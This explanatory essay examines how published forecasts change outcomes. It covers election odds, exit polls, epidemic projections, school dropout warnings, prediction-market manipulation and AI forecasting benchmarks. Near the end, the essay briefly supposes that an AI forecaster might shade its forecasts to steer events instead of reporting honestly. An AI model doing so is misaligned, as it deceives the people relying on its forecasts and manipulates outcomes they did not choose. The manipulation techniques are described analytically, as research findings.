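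In the summer of 2026, a poll of likely voters in Maine's US Senate race put the Democrat, Troy Jackson, ahead of the Republican, Susan Collins, by 49% to 46%. Bettors on Polymarket gave the Democrats a 68% chance of winning the seat. Tufts Now's *Could Prediction Markets Replace Election Polling* (2026) gives both figures. The 68% chance sounds more decisive than the three-point lead in the poll.

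Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how this difference affects readers. They asked 4,151 Americans from a Pew Research Center panel to read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared the reader's views. Some readers saw A's expected vote share, from 45% to 55%, others saw the equivalent chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and a third group saw both. The results below, with 95% confidence intervals, are for readers who saw the most favourable forecast.

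| Forecast shown | Vote share the reader expected | Reader's estimate of A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% (55.3 to 57.6) | 59.6% (58.1 to 61.0) |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% (63.0 to 66.2) | 69.9% (67.9 to 71.9) |

Across all the forecasts, readers who saw a chance of winning were also more certain of the result, by 7 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval about 5 to 9). Some of them confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same number for A's vote share, compared with 0.6% of those who saw only a vote share.

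*Price as Focal Point* (2026), an essay on betting markets, argues that the public treats an 80% chance as near-certain. The readers in this experiment instead took an 87% chance to be only 70%, but they also expected candidate A to win by almost two to one.

*New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey supported by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. The survey found that prediction market odds shift voters' views of which candidates are electable. This could matter in a primary, where someone who likes two candidates may choose the one who seems more likely to win in November, but it need not change any votes in a general election.

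### Intentions and paid votes

About 93% of readers in every group of the Pew experiment said they would vote. Westwood and colleagues saw a slight drop among those shown more extreme chances of winning, but they treat this result as exploratory. Telling a researcher that you will vote takes no effort, so they also designed a game in which voting cost money.

The researchers recruited 1,171 people from an online panel to play five rounds each. Every player started with $15 and was randomly assigned to one of two teams. A vote cost $1 and made the player's team more likely to win. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's vote share and its chance of winning. The researchers said these figures came from a poll of the players, but had chosen them at random.

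Players voted less often when the stated chance of winning was further from 50%. A stated chance 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2).

The researchers detected no effect of the vote share on voting. But the vote share was never more than 10 points from even, and the estimated effect of a 10-point gap ranges from a fall of about 5 points in voting to a rise of about 2, so the game doesn't rule out an effect.

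Players were not simply trying to make the most money. A vote cost $1 and could change a player's winnings by $4 if it decided the round, so voting made financial sense only if the chance of deciding the round was above 25%. In a follow-up with 238 players, the researchers varied the stated size of the group from about 32 to 512 people, which should have changed that calculation, and found no difference in behaviour. They conclude that people rely on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter.

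That makes it more plausible that the effect carries over to large elections, but its size could be quite different because the players had no party loyalty to their team and no campaign urging them to vote. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. This is only a correlation, and people who care less about politics may also pay less attention to how close a race is.

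### Voting after the result is known

A French reform made it possible to study real votes. Before 2005, French territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, voted partly or entirely after mainland France, so most people there could learn the winner from exit polls before they voted. Since 2005, these territories have voted on Saturday, a day before the mainland. Territories east of the mainland had always voted too early to learn the result.

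Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared the two groups in presidential elections:

| | Average turnout, 2002 | Average turnout, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern territories | 55% | 64% |
| Western territories | 46% | 65% |

Turnout rose everywhere, but much more in the west. The researchers estimate from this comparison that knowing the result had lowered turnout by 11 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. When they analysed all six presidential elections from 1981 to 2012 and included mainland France, their estimates ranged from 6 to 18 points, depending on how they allowed for long-term trends and differences in population.

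Something else might have raised turnout in the west at the same time, so the researchers looked at parliamentary elections, in which the local seat is still undecided when people vote. The west's extra rise in those elections was 4 points with a standard error of 5, so there was no clear change. This supports their explanation, although a test based on nine territories could easily miss another cause that raised turnout by a few points.

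A later study found a smaller effect. Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before voting ended in the second round of the 2017 French presidential election, and *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout then fell by 3 to 4 points. Many voters may never have seen the foreign reports, which could partly explain the smaller effect.

Morton and colleagues also looked for a bandwagon effect, in which voters favour a candidate because that candidate is expected to win. Before the reform, a bigger lead on the mainland was associated with a bigger lead in the western territories, but afterwards the relationship reversed. This evidence is much weaker than that on turnout, because it covers only two elections after the reform, with two rounds each, and has no comparison group. It also can't show whether people switched to the winner or whether the winner's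 existing supporters became keener to vote.

The exit poll estimates broadcast at 8 p.m. were usually within 0.3 points of a candidate's final share, so they gave voters more certainty than a forecast could. An ordinary forecast of a 70% or 80% chance would probably have had less effect on turnout.

Even this large change in behaviour had almost no effect on who became president. The western territories have about 1.5% of the French electorate, so an 11-point fall in their turnout removes less than 0.2% of the country's possible votes.

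### False popularity in a music market

A chart of popular songs can influence people much as a forecast does, by showing them what others are likely to choose. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts created an online market in which 12,207 participants listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. They then inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits and the real hits failures.

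For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes one way this can happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but enough others choose what they think is best to make the better option more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too.

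Suppose that 70% of listeners prefer song A to song B, but a chart falsely puts B first. If 20% of listeners download whatever is at the top and everyone else follows their own taste, A gets 0.8 × 70% = 56% of new downloads. The chart raises B's share from 30% to 44%, which is a large effect on individual listeners, but A gradually catches up and takes first place. If 40% of listeners follow the chart, A gets only 42% and B stays on top. A regains first place as long as fewer than about 29% of listeners follow the chart.

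Popularity can also affect what people make. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing participants how popular each image was reduced diversity and slowed improvement. Participants preferred to build on popular images and made less disruptive changes to them. A popularity chart judged only by whether its top images stayed popular would look accurate, because nobody would see the images participants might otherwise have made.

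### Why effects on individuals can cancel out

A confident election forecast can hurt the leading candidate by making supporters complacent, so that fewer of them vote. It can also help the leader by discouraging the other side's supporters or by drawing voters through a bandwagon effect. In the voting game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players reacted differently depending on whether their team was ahead or behind.

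A hypothetical election shows how much a forecast's effect depends on which voters react to it. Suppose 51% of the electorate supports one candidate, 60% of each side would normally vote, and the final vote share varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 3 points. The leader then has a 63% chance of winning. Suppose also that, as in the game, turnout falls by 1.7 points for every 10 points the published forecast is from 50%.

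| Who reacts to the forecast | Leader's chance after a forecast of 50% | After 70% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on both sides | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| A quarter of the leader's supporters | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| All of the leader's supporters | 63% | 44% | 25% |

Each person who reacts does so equally strongly in all three rows. If both sides react, they lose the same proportion of their votes, so the forecast doesn't affect the result. If only the leader's supporters react, the forecast is self-defeating, and in the last row only a forecast of about 57% would still be correct after publication.

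A small bandwagon effect could reverse even the most extreme result in the table. After the 90% forecast in the last row, the leader's expected vote share is 48%. If 3% of the people who voted switched from the other candidate to the leader, that share would return to 51% and the chance of winning to 63%.

Westwood and colleagues suggest that the effect may have differed between the parties in the 2016 US presidential election, when published forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. Forecasts were more prominent in outlets with liberal audiences, and in the Pew experiment they raised certainty most when the reader's own candidate was ahead. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so a modest difference in turnout between the parties could have mattered. But the game does not establish that there was such a difference, which would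 require Democrats to have seen more forecasts or party supporters to have reacted less evenly than the players did.

### What it would take to estimate a response function

To estimate the response function for an election, researchers would have to show people a range of forecasts and show some people none. Both of the main experiments by Westwood and colleagues gave every participant some kind of forecast, so the results can be used to compare an extreme forecast with an even one, but not with no forecast.

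Researchers would also need to measure actual votes separately for each side, find out how many people on each side see forecasts in ordinary life, and work out how the change in votes affects the chance of winning. They would still miss reactions by people other than voters. For example, FBI director James Comey said he wrote to Congress about reopening the investigation into Clinton's emails because he was certain Clinton would win. Donors and campaign staff also decide where to spend money and time based on how close a race looks.

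An artificial market avoids some of these problems because researchers can run several copies of it, show a different ranking in each, and observe the collective result directly. Such experiments are expensive, however. Participants in the same market influence one another, so a market of thousands of people provides only one observation of the collective result.

People may respond differently to a forecast when they know it came from an AI system. Westwood and colleagues told readers in the Pew experiment that the figures came from "a prominent group of statisticians". Researchers could test the effect of an AI label by varying the label and the number independently, so that some people see an 80% forecast attributed to statisticians and others see the same forecast attributed to an AI. They could then compare how much behaviour changes between, say, a 50% and an 80% forecast under each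 label.

Asking people how much they trust AI would not answer this question. A depositor may think an AI's forecast of a bank run is worthless and still withdraw money, because other depositors might believe it.

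## Forecasts in use: epidemics, schools and betting markets

An experimenter can show a forecast to some people and withhold it from others. Outside experiments, everyone who could affect the outcome may see the same forecast, so researchers need other evidence of what would have happened without it. Some use official records to reconstruct the order of events. Others compare people just above and just below the cut-off for a warning, or study what happens when a market opens or changes its rules.

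### Epidemic projections

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published projections of the Covid-19 epidemic in Britain and the United States, known as Report 9. Their computer model, CovidSim, simulated individual people and their contacts at home, school and work and in the wider community. The researchers projected that the milder measures Britain then favoured would leave hospitals with far more critically ill patients than they could treat. The British government changed its strategy at once and adopted almost all of the team's recommendations within days.

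Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that the Imperial model may have changed the epidemic by influencing scientific advisers, ministers and the public. By 9 March, the government's advisory group, SAGE, was recommending some combination of measures from a list. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March and two days later called for schools to close immediately. The effect on the public is more speculative. People in many places reduced their contacts before any government told them to, but they may have been reacting to case numbers rather than to a model.

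This evidence depends mainly on timing. SAGE had already made its advice firmer by 9 March as the epidemic worsened, and it might have done so again without Report 9.

Critics later called Report 9's projections too pessimistic because fewer people fell ill and died than in the scenarios without strict measures. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that these were conditional forecasts of what would happen if the government did not act. The government did act, so the outcome could not test them. An unconditional prediction that hospitals would be overwhelmed would have been self-defeating, but Report 9 also included projections for stricter policies, and the model helped determine which of its scenarios would apply.

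A fairer test compares the outcome with the projection for the policy the government adopted. However, CovidSim's results depend heavily on how far social distancing reduces contacts, which depends on how people interpret the rules. For much of the pandemic, Germany allowed a household to meet one additional person. Someone could obey this rule by seeing the same friend every time or a different friend each night. If people become more careful because of an alarming graph, publishing it changes what the policy achieves, so even a forecast conditional on the policy can alter its own accuracy.

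Misreading the record may also have affected later policy. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that the controversy over the Imperial projections may have made ministers more reluctant to order a short lockdown in autumn 2020, when SAGE was urging one. They think that people should consider a model's effects when judging it afterwards, but that modellers should not adjust their results to produce those effects, a practice they call "wishful modelling".

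### School dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is a reason to measure whether a warning changes outcomes rather than assume it does, even when the warning goes to people whose job is to act on it. Between 2012 and 2023, the state's education department used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, their school and their community to estimate the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk and advised schools to attend to the high-risk students first.

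*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade forecasts for about 215,000 students with what happened later.

| Label | Approximate share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | under 70% |

The system ranked students well, but its probabilities were too low. Among White students given about a 35% chance of graduating, around 80% graduated. Someone who assumed the warnings worked could take this gap as proof, because a warning that helps students graduate makes the forecast look too low.

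The researchers estimated the labels' effect using a regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a cut-off. The department labelled students high-risk if their estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%. A student with an estimate of 75.4% was therefore high-risk, while one with 75.6% was moderate-risk. Two such students are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would show the label's effect.

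Labelling a student high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labelling a student moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Although Perdomo and colleagues looked only at districts that used the system, they could not rule out that the labels did nothing. They also could not rule out a worthwhile benefit. A rise of 5 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, they would have needed roughly four times as many students near the cut-off.

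The comparison measures only the effect of the label. Staff could also see the estimated probability, but it was almost the same on both sides of the cut-off, so the comparison would miss any effect of the number itself. The labels may also have affected students far from the cut-off differently. Even so, an effect of about 5 points could explain little of the 45-point gap between forecast and outcome, most of which was probably ordinary miscalibration.

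The warnings may have had little effect because schools did not know what to do with them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. Staff may also have learned little from the forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about schools and districts alone could be used to choose students for extra help about as effectively as the forecasts. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

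Randomised trials of similar systems also found little effect. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools than in the others, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

### Market prices as public forecasts

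On a prediction market, a price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens works as a public forecast that the event has about a 60% chance of happening. Combined monthly trading on the two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to figures cited in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

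*Price as Focal Point* describes how a betting market's price could help bring about the event it forecasts. When the price moves, people take the change as a sign of what informed traders believe. Donors, journalists and officials then adjust their behaviour, which makes the event more likely. The essay predicts that this effect will be strongest when the price change lasts, no poll or rival market points the other way, and journalists treat that market as the one to cite. It also predicts that donors, party figures and the media will respond more than ordinary voters.

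Its main political example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 US presidential race. Before the debate with Donald Trump on 27 June, Polymarket traders put the chance that Biden would withdraw at about 19%. It rose to 33% during the debate and to roughly 50% by the next day. By early July, people had bet nearly $80 million on related contracts. Donors and party leaders deciding whether to abandon Biden could see that traders now considered a withdrawal as likely as not. Biden withdrew on 21 July.

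The essay acknowledges that this sequence does not show whether the price hastened the withdrawal, because the same people had also watched the debate, read the polls and followed the news. To isolate the effect of a price, a researcher needs something that moves the price without changing the candidate's prospects in any other way. According to the essay, no known study has done this for an election.

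As a partial substitute, the essay proposes an index of how likely a price change is to influence people. The index multiplies measures of how persistent the change is, how far traders agree on its direction, and how widely the trading is spread among them. The essay applies it to the price of a contract on a Trump victory after three events in 2024.

| Event | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
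|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | 0.22 |

The index values are rough. The essay had no direct figures for how widely trading was spread, so it assumed the same moderate value for all three events, and agreement was estimated from descriptions of the trading. The low value for the debate comes from the contract on Trump's victory, so it is a poor guide to the Biden case, where the odds of withdrawal kept rising after the debate. The essay also does not test whether donors or journalists responded more when the index was high.

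The essay considers the evidence for a loop stronger in finance, where people react to prices quickly and visibly. In April 2024, after a report of high inflation, the market-implied chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Traders and firms used the new figure in their decisions, but the Federal Reserve decided whether to cut rates, and the essay does not claim that the odds determined its choice.

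### Moving the price

A trader can corrupt a market's record by manipulating the price, the event, or the measurement that settles the bet. Insider trading is a different problem because it can make prices more accurate at other traders' expense.

A trader who wants a candidate to look popular can buy that candidate's contracts. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated how much money this takes. The simulated market had 100 bettors, each with a noisy view of a candidate's true standing, and one very rich trader, or "whale", who always overvalued the contract. When the whale overvalued it by 10 points, the whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error in the price.

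They also derived a formula for the error once the price settles:

price error = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation.

The other traders pull the price towards the true value and the whale pulls it towards a false one, each in proportion to their money. If the true value is 50% and a whale with 40% of the money keeps trading as if it were 60%, the price settles at 54%. The formula has no threshold, so the 40% figure depends on how stubborn the whale is. In an even race, a whale with only 10% of the money who kept buying as if victory were certain would push the price to 55%.

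Distortions lasted longer when the other bettors were slow to learn or when all of them copied the market price, which then swung up and down. Moderate copying made little difference. Well-informed bettors made money from the whale's mistake, which gives real traders a reason to correct such errors. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects of known manipulation attempts faded quickly.

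In real markets, whales can be hard to tell from well-informed traders. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who bet $45 million on Trump in 2024 and temporarily pushed up the odds. Trump won, so the bet may have made the price more accurate. *Price as Focal Point* reports that the effect of a given order size on Polymarket's presidential price fell more than tenfold as the election approached. A much smaller trade could therefore have moved the price in the summer, when donors were deciding whether to keep supporting Biden.

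In the simulation, the price never affects the candidate's true standing, so a false price can only worsen the market's record. If real voters or donors followed the price, the candidate's standing would move toward it, and the record would understate the original error.

### Moving the event

A trader can also make money by causing the event they bet on. Suppose someone buys 10,000 contracts on a concert selling out, at 60 cents each. They will gain $4,000 if it sells out and lose $6,000 if it does not. If 40 tickets at $50 each are left at the end, the trader can buy them all for $2,000 and still make $2,000. The market's record will show only that an event given a 60% chance happened. Unlike a self-fulfilling forecast, this does not require anyone to believe the price or even see it.

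A national election is much harder for one person to change, but a candidate can lose their own race on purpose. Kalshi bans candidates from trading on their own elections. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina, and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race, not for trying to change the result (ABC News, *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races*, 2026). About half of US states broadly ban betting on elections, partly so that people vote for the candidate they prefer rather than the one they bet on.

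### Moving the measurement

Dai and colleagues, at Stanford University and Singapore Management University, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. An automated service settled the contract by combining prices from several exchanges at the close. A trader who held the contract could therefore buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to change the result.

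The contract began trading on 12 February 2026, so the researchers could compare trading on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, before and after that date. The imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period grew by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the result was still close to even, which is when a small price change is most likely to affect it. Within ten seconds, about a quarter of the price movement reversed in the close cases and a tenth in the others, whereas a movement caused by traders acting on real news would have lasted longer.

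Bitcoin was higher at the closing instant, so the contract settled correctly under its own rules. But the rise reversed within seconds, and it would have misled anyone who read the contract's price as a forecast of where Bitcoin was heading.

The researchers classed about 1,600 periods as manipulated, the tenth with the most unusual last-second trading. A side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal periods, but 34% of the time in manipulated periods when the late trading went against it. For a price of 95%, that raises the expected Brier score from about 0.01 to about 0.31. Late trading in favour of the likely winner would make the market look more accurate.

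The 34% figure alone does not prove manipulation, because any large order against the favourite makes an upset more likely, whatever the motive. Traders might innocently be hedging, buying or selling Bitcoin to offset possible losses on the contract. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation because a nearly certain contract leaves almost nothing to hedge, and hedgers would usually trade throughout the five minutes rather than all at once at the end.

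They also traced profits through Polymarket's public trading records and identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. In the manipulated periods, these accounts made $8.2 million while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. In the rest, the accounts broke even. However, the researchers chose the accounts for their profits, so some of the owners may only have been lucky.

The best evidence came from a rule change in August 2026. After press reports about the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from 14 August it averaged over the last 60 seconds. A price push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The last-second surge and the reversals largely disappeared, and late trading against the favourite no longer caused more upsets than usual. Polymarket's 15-minute contract was also harder to manipulate.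 It had the same settlement rule as the original five-minute contract, but late trading increased by only about 7% and the researchers found no reversal.

Bets on elections settle on people's decision about who won, not on a closing price that traders could move. On some markets, holders of a digital token vote on disputed results. *Price as Focal Point* points out that prices on these markets include a guess about how the vote will go. If a few large holders can control the vote, a price can correctly predict the settlement but be wrong about the event, and it will still count as a success in the market's record.

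### The 2026 US midterm elections

The November 2026 midterms were the first major US elections since prediction markets became mainstream. By July, people had bet more than $197 million on the results, according to an NBC News analysis cited in National Journal's *The risky bet of prediction markets* (2026). A week before the vote, The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reported that experts feared people might take extreme measures to sway the markets, or that voters might trust the odds too much and blame fraud if the results differed.

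*Prediction Markets’ Credibility ‘On the Line’ in Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that described the midterms as a test of the markets' forecasting. The markets could do well on that test because traders understood the races or because their prices influenced the races. Kalshi's defence of its markets has the same problem. The company told the Associated Press that events given a 60% chance happen nearly 60% of the time, and that traders who bet on the correct outcome keep manipulation in check. The first claim is about calibration, which a self-fulfilling forecast can also achieve. The second covers attempts to move the price, but a trader who changes the event itself can profit by making their own bet correct.

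Wisconsin's primary for governor earlier in the year shows how little can be learned from a single race. Markets heavily favoured a candidate who lost. The odds might have made that candidate's supporters complacent, but the polls were also far off, so traders may have relied on bad polls.

The other case was the primary for mayor of Los Angeles, in which market odds favoured the Republican Spencer Pratt to finish second and reach the runoff. ABC News reported that while officials were still counting the votes, online influencers accused them of cheating to keep Pratt out and cited the odds as evidence. Voting had ended, so the odds could no longer affect it, but they could still affect whether people believed the count.

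## The public records of AI forecasters

On the two main public benchmarks, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Few people had any reason to act on those forecasts, so the results are good evidence of foresight but weaker evidence of how accurate the same systems would be if many people followed their forecasts.

### FutureEval

The forecasting site Metaculus has a programme called FutureEval that tests AI systems on events that have not happened yet. It runs the major AI models on most of the site's open questions, using the same simple prompt, and ranks them. Every four months Metaculus also holds a tournament, with $50,000 in prizes, for bots built by outside developers. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, answer some of the same questions.

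Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the Spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed an hour and a half later. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions and had three days for each. Neither group could see the other's forecasts.

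For the main comparison, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

where each probability is the one the team gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means that the professionals did better. If the bots say 80% and the professionals say 90%, the bots lose 12 points if the event happens and gain 69 if it does not.

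| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the latest result, gives the professionals a lead of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. The interval in the table is calculated from that p-value and is wide enough that either team could be several points better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −0.26 is like giving the actual outcome a 59.8% probability when the professionals gave it 60%. The score of −20.03 from a year earlier is like giving it 49%.

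The best individual professionals still outperform the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. It uses two kinds of yes-or-no question. "Dataset" questions fill standard templates with data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from betting and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. A system can appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts.

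The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in a test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these differences from the superforecasters is statistically significant, but that does not show that the systems are equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

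The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone in 2024, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

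Market questions raise a different problem, because forecasters can see and copy the current market price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI system's score on these questions may therefore reflect traders' foresight more than its own. If the price influenced the event, the score also partly reflects that influence.

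### Trading profits

A trader can't profit by copying the market price, so profits are a more demanding test of whether an AI's forecasts contain information that other people don't have. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) repeats two claims by company founders. One said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said an AI was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. Alexander believes both claims, but they are the founders' own accounts.

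The Kalshi profit would be hard to explain by luck. If every bet were fair, the chance of multiplying a stake by 57,000 would be at most 1 in 57,000, however the trader placed the bets. Luck would be plausible only if tens of thousands of people had tried something equally risky, or if the trader had opened many accounts and mentioned only one. A 25% gain is much weaker evidence against luck, because many investors achieve that in a good year.

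These profits can be consistent with the finding that no system demonstrably beats the market on ForecastBench, because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while a system on the benchmark also has to answer ordinary questions.

Even a genuine profit doesn't prove that a trader can predict events. Suppose an AI is famous for its profits and other traders copy it. Its owner buys a contract at 50 cents, announces the purchase, and sells at 60 cents after the followers have bought. The owner makes 20% before the event is due, even if the AI chose the contract at random. An auditor could exclude such gains by counting only contracts that the owner held until they settled, but some of the remaining profits could come from changing the event or manipulating the settlement, as in the Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket.

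*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) recommends that developers test their final systems by trying to profit on live markets, and report the results by topic and by how far ahead the system forecast. This breakdown would also help detect whether a system influenced its own results. Profits on weather markets would be good evidence of foresight, while the same profits on thinly traded political contracts could come partly from the system's trades moving the price.

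### Who could have acted on the forecasts

Metaculus hides forecasts on FutureEval to prevent copying, so it doesn't need to keep them hidden until the outcome is known. In 2024, Metaculus told entrants that it would publish all bots' comments after a question closed. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* still required each bot to explain its reasoning for every forecast in a comment. If Metaculus still publishes these comments when a question closes, anyone can read them for weeks or months before the event, and the forecasts don't stay secret until the outcome is known.

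Their influence is still likely to be very small. The published results for FutureEval and ForecastBench don't mention anyone acting on a bot's forecast, and anyone who wanted to would have to find it among hundreds of others. Many of the outcomes would also be hard to influence even with a large audience, as these examples from Spring 2026 show.

| Question | Could a widely read forecast change the answer? |
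|---|---|
| Where will March 2026 rank among the warmest Marches on record? | No |
| How many cars will Tesla deliver in the first quarter? | Slightly, if buyers hurry or wait |
| What will petrol cost in the US in April? | Slightly, if drivers or traders stock up |
| Will OpenAI file to sell shares by mid-March? | Possibly, if it changes what investors expect |
| Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May? | Possibly, if officials or lobbyists respond to it |

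Forecasts can most easily influence outcomes that depend on a few people's decisions, or on what many people expect one another to do. Share prices, the subject of some ForecastBench questions, are of the second kind. A forecast could also affect scores on the benchmark's prediction-market questions, even when it cannot affect the event. Paleka and colleagues note that ForecastBench has scored unresolved questions against the crowd's current forecast. If traders followed an AI's published forecast, the market price would move towards it, and the AI would look more accurate before the question was resolved.

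Forecasting companies already publish predictions about events that people could change. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) links to forecasts by Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, on a Senate election in Michigan and on whether the NASDAQ share index will fall by at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. Alexander asked FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems about a new philanthropic effort against respiratory infections such as the common cold. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. Donors who read those figures might give up on the project, which would make the forecasts more accurate. They might instead conclude that it needs more money, which could make the forecasts too low.

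### From unread to widely read

A system's track record on forecasts that nobody read shows how well it predicts what would happen without its influence. Once people act on its forecasts, its accuracy also depends on how they respond, so the same system can look more accurate to one client than to another.

Suppose a system gives a 2% chance of a measles outbreak, which is correct if the health ministry keeps up its vaccination programme. The expected Brier score is 0.02. The ministry reads the forecast and cuts the programme to save money, which raises the chance of an outbreak to 20% and worsens the forecast's expected score to 0.19. Suppose the system also correctly gives a share a 60% chance of rising, and investors who read the forecast buy until the chance is 75%. The expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.21. The system's forecasting skill is unchanged in both cases.

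Metaculus presents FutureEval as a guide to how far to trust an AI's forecast that a risk is "improbable enough to ignore safely". But ignoring a risk can make it larger, as the ministry found, and testing an AI on forecasts that nobody reads would not reveal this effect.

A capable system might predict the ministry's response and account for it. But the benchmarks don't measure how well systems predict responses to their own forecasts, because there are hardly any responses to predict. They also can't show whether a system would use this ability to report honestly or to steer the outcome. For example, the three concert models described earlier had identical records until the newspaper published their forecasts.

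The effect of an audience also depends on whether people consult different systems or the same one. Suppose 1,000 depositors use a bank that can survive 300 withdrawals, and each depositor withdraws if their AI adviser predicts a run. Each adviser gives a false alarm on 10% of days. If the advisers' errors are independent, about 100 depositors withdraw on a typical day and the bank is almost certain to survive. If everyone uses the same adviser, there is a 10% chance each day that all 1,000 withdraw and the bank fails. The advisers are equally accurate in both cases before anyone acts on their forecasts, but the shared false alarm becomes correct because it causes the run.

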